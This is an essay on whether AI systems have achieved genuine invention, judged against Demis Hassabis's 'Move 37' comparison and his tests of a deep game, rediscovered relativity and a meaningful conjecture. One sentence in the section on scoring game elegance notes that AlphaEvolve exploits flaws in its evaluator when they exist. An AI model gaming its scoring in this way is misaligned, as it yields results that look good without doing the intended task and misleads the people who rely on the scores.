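Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. One improvement was on the "kissing number", the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous best. Davis noted that the proven upper limit is 868, and thought the theoretical work behind the 592 figure was more likely to be fruitful.

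Davis was impressed by the range of problems and by the drop from millions of samples to thousands. His main complaint was that DeepMind hadn't listed the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to improve the record, or said how much human time, computing power and trial and error the successes took.

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported on all 67 problems they had tried with AlphaEvolve, including the failures. They say that setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, told the magazine that an expert in the right field could have got any one of these results in a few months. The team took a day or two for each, often without being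 experts in the field.

For one problem, the team combined three DeepMind systems. AlphaEvolve built new Kakeya sets, finite sets of points that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think proved a formula for their size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The new sets were smaller than earlier ones only in the formula's lower-order terms. For a harder, four-dimensional version, AlphaEvolve's construction was close to one already in the literature. The team hadn't given AlphaEvolve that paper, though it may have been in Gemini's training data.

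Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to look for. They say it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need "genuinely new, deep insights".

The gains in Google's own computing are easier to value. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a scheduling rule the system discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a way to divide up large matrix multiplications that made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This probably matters more to Google than the 48-multiplication method, but it's the kind of improvement that engineers make all the time.

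### The 2026 exponent bound

In August 2026 DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication, working with three of the six people behind the existing record for very large matrices. The record is an upper bound on the exponent ω, the lowest power of n that the number of steps can approach as n × n matrices grow. Strassen had shown that ω is below 2.81, and by 2025 the bound was 2.371339. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger et al., 2026) lowered it to 2.371177.

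Earlier researchers had reduced the task to an optimization problem in which every valid solution proves a bound on ω. People reformulated this problem to run on modern AI hardware, which let them adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. They also wrote a new optimizer, which by itself lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then edited the optimizer, scoring each version by the bound it reached after about five hours on one graphics chip. This raised the total improvement to about 0.000162, roughly 40% of which came from AlphaEvolve. A separate program checked the final bound in exact arithmetic.

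Dupont and colleagues expected that a much larger improvement would need new mathematical ideas, and they were soon proved right. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) used the same approach to lower the bound slightly, to 2.37115924. By then, OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics had produced much lower bounds. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI got below 2.258 in late September and reached 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. In November, OpenAI released a preprint arguing that ω is exactly 9/4 and reported that it had formalized the result in Lean. Together, the September and October results improved on DeepMind's August bound by about 750 times as much as that bound had improved on the previous one.

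None of this makes matrix multiplication faster in practice. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm for the 9/4 bound but calls it "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only for impossibly large matrices.

### Does "Move 37 moment" fit?

Hassabis's comparison works well for the goal and the scoring. People gave AlphaGo the goal of winning at Go, and AlphaEvolve the goal of using as few multiplications as possible. Both systems could score their attempts automatically, but AlphaEvolve's score was more reliable because a computer can check the 48 products immediately, whereas AlphaGo had to estimate whether a stone would help it win many moves later.

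The comparison with move 37 works less well for surprise. Experts first thought move 37 was a mistake, but a correct method with 48 multiplications was clearly an improvement on the record of 49. The surprise was that a general-purpose system had beaten a 56-year-old record. In the Lean community's discussion thread *AlphaEvolve* (Eric, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that the system's applications were "mostly about shaving off decimal places or algebra". Six months later Kim Morrison, another mathematician, called the larger study "wild".

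People have learned a little from the 48-multiplication method. Dumas and colleagues worked out some of its symmetries and turned it into a more useful form, but they say the origin of such symmetries remains unclear. The method hasn't yet changed how people multiply matrices in the way that AlphaGo changed the moves Go players try.

Another of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, published two months before Hassabis's essay, better fits the description "Move 37 moment". Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues were studying permutations, the possible orderings of a deck of n cards. They wanted pairs of orderings with a large "d-invariant", a measure of how complicated the set of orderings between them is. AlphaEvolve ran overnight and produced about 50 lines of Python for generating such pairs. Ellenberg noticed that when n was a power of 2, the program could be simplified to about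 five lines. The group then found that the orderings between the program's pairs formed huge hypercubes, the higher-dimensional versions of a cube.

Quanta Magazine quotes Ellenberg as saying, "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes." Williamson said mathematicians had overlooked the structure for 50 years. As with move 37, the goal was fixed and the scoring automatic, but the result surprised experts and taught them something about their subject. The scoring did not reward hypercubes, though, so mathematicians had to recognize that the program had found something more interesting than a high score.

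## What would count as invention, and has any AI managed it?

Hassabis has named three achievements that he would count as invention. An AI could create a game as deep and elegant as Go, work out relativity from what physicists knew before Einstein, or pose a conjecture as meaningful as the Riemann hypothesis. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis ties these tests to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He would want "several examples" of such achievements before he considered a system even a candidate for AGI, and he would then want an exhaustive search for gaps in its abilities.

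### Why a clear goal matters

Hassabis looks for three things in a problem before he tries today's methods on it, and Go has all three. The problem should have a space of combinations too large to search by brute force, enough data to learn the shape of that space (or a simulator to generate more), and a clear objective to maximise or minimise.

Inventing a game has the first two. The number of possible rule sets is enormous, thousands of existing games could serve as data, and a computer can simulate any new game by playing it. But a program can't measure a game's elegance the way it can count the points at the end of a game of Go and record a win or a loss. A programmer could score stand-ins for elegance, such as short rules, fair odds and a winner who stays in doubt until late. But betting on whether 101 coin tosses will produce more heads or tails meets all three criteria, and nobody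 would study that game. Adding a reward for skill would exclude it, but the search could then exploit another flaw in the scoring, as AlphaEvolve does when its evaluator has one.

Matching the experiments would not single out special relativity either, because Lorentz's older theory, which kept the aether (the medium that light supposedly travelled through), makes the same predictions. Physicists preferred Einstein's theory because it explained more with fewer assumptions. Programs like Graffiti can supply open conjectures, but no formula picks out the ones worth a century of work. Hassabis calls asking the right question "the hardest part of science".

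### Games that programs have invented

Programs were inventing board games well before AlphaGo. In the late 2000s Cameron Browne, a computer scientist in Australia, built Ludi, a program that wrote each game as a formal set of rules and bred new games by mixing and mutating the rules of old ones. It played each new game against itself and measured 57 features, such as how often the lead changed. Browne had people rank existing games and used their rankings to weight the features. Of the nearly 1,400 games Ludi bred, only 19 passed its checks for playability.

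The best known is Yavalath. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses. A player who threatens to make four forces the opponent to block, and sometimes the only blocking move gives the opponent a losing line of three. This is at least a small case of elegance, because two short rules produce a tactic that neither one states.

A publisher sold Yavalath, and people enjoy it, but it has far less depth and a much smaller following than Go. If invention only means creating a game, Ludi did it years before move 37, so Hassabis's test depends entirely on the words "deep and elegant".

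Browne's method partly answers the claim that nobody can score elegance, since people's rankings can supply the score. But it's likely to work best for games that resemble the ones people ranked, and Go would have been unusual in any collection. GAVEL, a 2024 system by Graham Todd and colleagues, uses a language model trained on about a thousand games to rewrite parts of their rules. It found playable games of kinds that its training games didn't cover, but it too relied on automatic stand-ins for quality.

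Players would have to judge the games, and they would need time. In a practical test, researchers might mix machine-made games with unfamiliar human ones, hide which is which, and see which ones strong players still choose to play after a year. That could show that a game is good, but it might take generations to find out whether it is as "worthy of study" (Hassabis's phrase in his anniversary essay) as Go.

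### Rediscovering relativity

The Einstein test comes in several versions. With Manyika, Hassabis proposed training an AI on knowledge up to 1910 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 he made the cutoff 1911, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), an account in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报 of a feature in *Nature*. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the AI must come up with the ideas in Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes one from May with a cutoff just before 1905. *The Einstein Test* (2025) presented the idea before any of these, and treats such rediscoveries as a sign of superintelligence.

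These versions differ in how much help the machine gets:

| Cutoff | Theory to find | Clues already in print |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Special relativity | Maxwell's equations for light, and failed attempts to detect the aether |
| 1905 | Special relativity | The same, plus Lorentz's 1904 equations, which special relativity reinterprets |
| 1910 or 1911 | General relativity | Special relativity, four-dimensional spacetime, and Einstein's 1907 idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable |

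The test for general relativity therefore starts from Einstein's first steps. An AI would still have a great deal to work out, since Einstein needed another eight years to get from his 1907 idea to the final equations.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a small version. Hla trained a model with 3.29 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of pre-1900 text, then on physics texts of the period, and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light "must be composed of disconnected parts", which is close to the idea of the photon. It also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers, and it mostly failed. Mentat quotes Hla as calling the near misses "sophisticated plausibility matching rather than genuine physical intuition".

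The model failed despite considerable help. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes reinforcement learning in which the model had to explain why its physics fails on the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. The choice of those problems was a hint, because physicists in 1900 faced many puzzles and didn't know which would overturn their theories. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed lift who can't tell gravity from acceleration, which is an even bigger hint.

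Leaks are just as hard to avoid. Another of Hla's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, acknowledges that the standard base model had seen some later text. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a larger model, talkie, with a 1930 cutoff, and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. 科技日报 attributes this to misdated documents and digitisation errors. For example, a reprint filed under its original date could carry a modern preface. Leaks and hints would make a success very hard to believe, though a failure would still count.

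The failures are weak evidence of what the best current systems could do, because models trained on old text are weak in general. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for how well models represent the past, two versions of talkie scored 20.3 and 22.6, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Even Qwen2.5 7B, a modern model about half talkie's size, scored 25.5. Hla's model is a quarter of talkie's size. Even a creative student would fail to discover relativity if they knew so little.

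Researchers could instead take a modern model and disguise the physics. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this on a 20-billion-parameter model with five episodes, three from the history of science and two made up. The model had to identify which of two explanations was the conceptual reinterpretation, such as Einstein's theory rather than Lorentz's aether. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the real names, and 48% or 53% when the names were replaced, depending on whether it saw statistics on how well each explanation fitted.

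Relativity was the exception, and the model got it right every time because it could recognise the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) whatever the symbols were called. Without relativity, the disguised scores fall to 35% and 42%. The test used only one modest model and 60 trials per condition, but it suggests relativity is a particularly bad choice for a disguised test.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models would fail even a clean test. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) accepts that they can generalise from many examples and increasingly derive consequences from premises. But Einstein had very little data to generalise from when he developed general relativity, and no one can deduce the premises of a new theory. Zahavy argues that finding them takes a "jump" that language models are "structurally incapable" of making, and that the models need a simulated physical world to ground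 it.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, and it came up with a different, wrong law of gravity for each. So a model can learn useful patterns in the data without finding the law behind them. The experiment is far from proving that no language model could ever find such a law.

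A single success wouldn't prove much, because researchers could collect thousands of answers and pick out the one that sounded like Einstein, which would mean supplying the judgment themselves. A later version of the 2025 proposal deals with this quite well. A committee chooses a breakthrough that the system has not prepared for, controls what the system can read, and waits for it to declare that it has an answer. Several successes under those conditions would be strong evidence.

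### A hypothesis about bacteria

Testing an AI on a recent unpublished discovery avoids much of the trouble with old texts. Google's AI co-scientist, in which several Gemini agents propose hypotheses and criticise each other's, was given a question that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had already answered but not published. Certain pieces of DNA spread among bacteria inside virus-like shells, and the team wanted to know how the same pieces reach so many species. A shell needs a tail to get into a bacterium, and each kind of tail fits only some hosts. The team had found that the shells take tails from many different viruses. The co-scientist produced the same hypothesis in about two days.

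Hassabis writes in his essay that it did so "independently". But *New Scientist* reported in March 2025 that the system had access to a 2023 paper in which the same team had already described the shells taking tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought this happened only when the virus was infecting the same cell. They later learned that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside the cell.

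The objection is right that the system had little to find. It usefully dropped a restriction that had misled the experts, but the central idea was already available to it. Penadés told the magazine that the pieces had all been published and the system had put them together. People had also chosen the question. In Hassabis's scheme this is extrapolation at most.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is off by about 130. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

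The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that it passed the Lean community's checks by the next day. Yates, a mathematician, suggests that the proof might be mathematics' move 37.

The comparison probably understates how difficult the proof was. Sceptics could say that AI solved earlier famous problems because they happened to suit it. But people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, points out in a quote included in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035.

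But the proof doesn't pass Hassabis's test, because Claude and Alpöge answered a question that Riemann had asked. Within a week, a colleague told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks genuine creativity because it has never come up with a question on the level of Riemann's. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts.

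That charge doesn't work against Hassabis, who drew the line between solving and posing in a conversation published months before the proof.

Häggström's other argument is harder to answer. A problem becomes prestigious through a social process that takes years, and the best models have been capable of independent research in mathematics for less than a year, so they fail the test almost by definition. Part of the Riemann hypothesis's importance comes from the hundreds of later theorems that assume it, and no new conjecture could have those.

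Hassabis can avoid this problem if he keeps to another of his formulations, a conjecture that "mathematicians agree is super meaningful". Experts can sometimes recognize a meaningful conjecture early. André Weil published a set of conjectures in 1949, and within about a decade they were motivating mathematicians to rebuild algebraic geometry. A machine's conjecture might need five or ten years to gain such recognition, so the absence of a recognized one in 2026 is weak evidence that machines can't pose meaningful conjectures.

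Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object to the proof itself, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians should want proofs they can share, follow and learn from. Traditionally, anyone with the training could check a proof without trusting someone else. Reading this one would take about 590 days at one line a second for eight hours a day. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

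"Empty" goes too far, because the hypothesis is now a theorem, and so are the results that depended on it. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians have not yet gained much understanding from the proof, which also matters for the question of invention. If the 17 million lines contain a new theory comparable to Galois's groups, the proof would be a much better example of invention than most newly posed conjectures, and Hassabis's line between solving and posing would be in the wrong place. If they contain a gigantic combination of known techniques, his line holds up well. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof to find out which it is. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about it.

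### When Hassabis expects AGI

Hassabis has come to expect AGI much sooner, though no AI has passed his tests. In a 2025 profile, TIME reported that he put AGI five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. In May 2026 he said around 2030, plus or minus a year, and in June three to five years. In October, a month before the Riemann proof, he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That means late 2028 to late 2029, which brings the latest date in his range forward by about six years and the earliest by less than two.

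澎湃新闻 links the change partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug design company that Hassabis also runs. This progress is weak support for a forecast about invention. Drug design has measurable goals, such as how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, so it suits his existing methods.

The new date also conflicts with what he told Manyika, which was that he expected conjectures and hypotheses to come from human experts "for the next decade or so", with AI as their tool. AGI by his definition would have to produce them itself, so he now seems to expect a machine that can do this before 2030.
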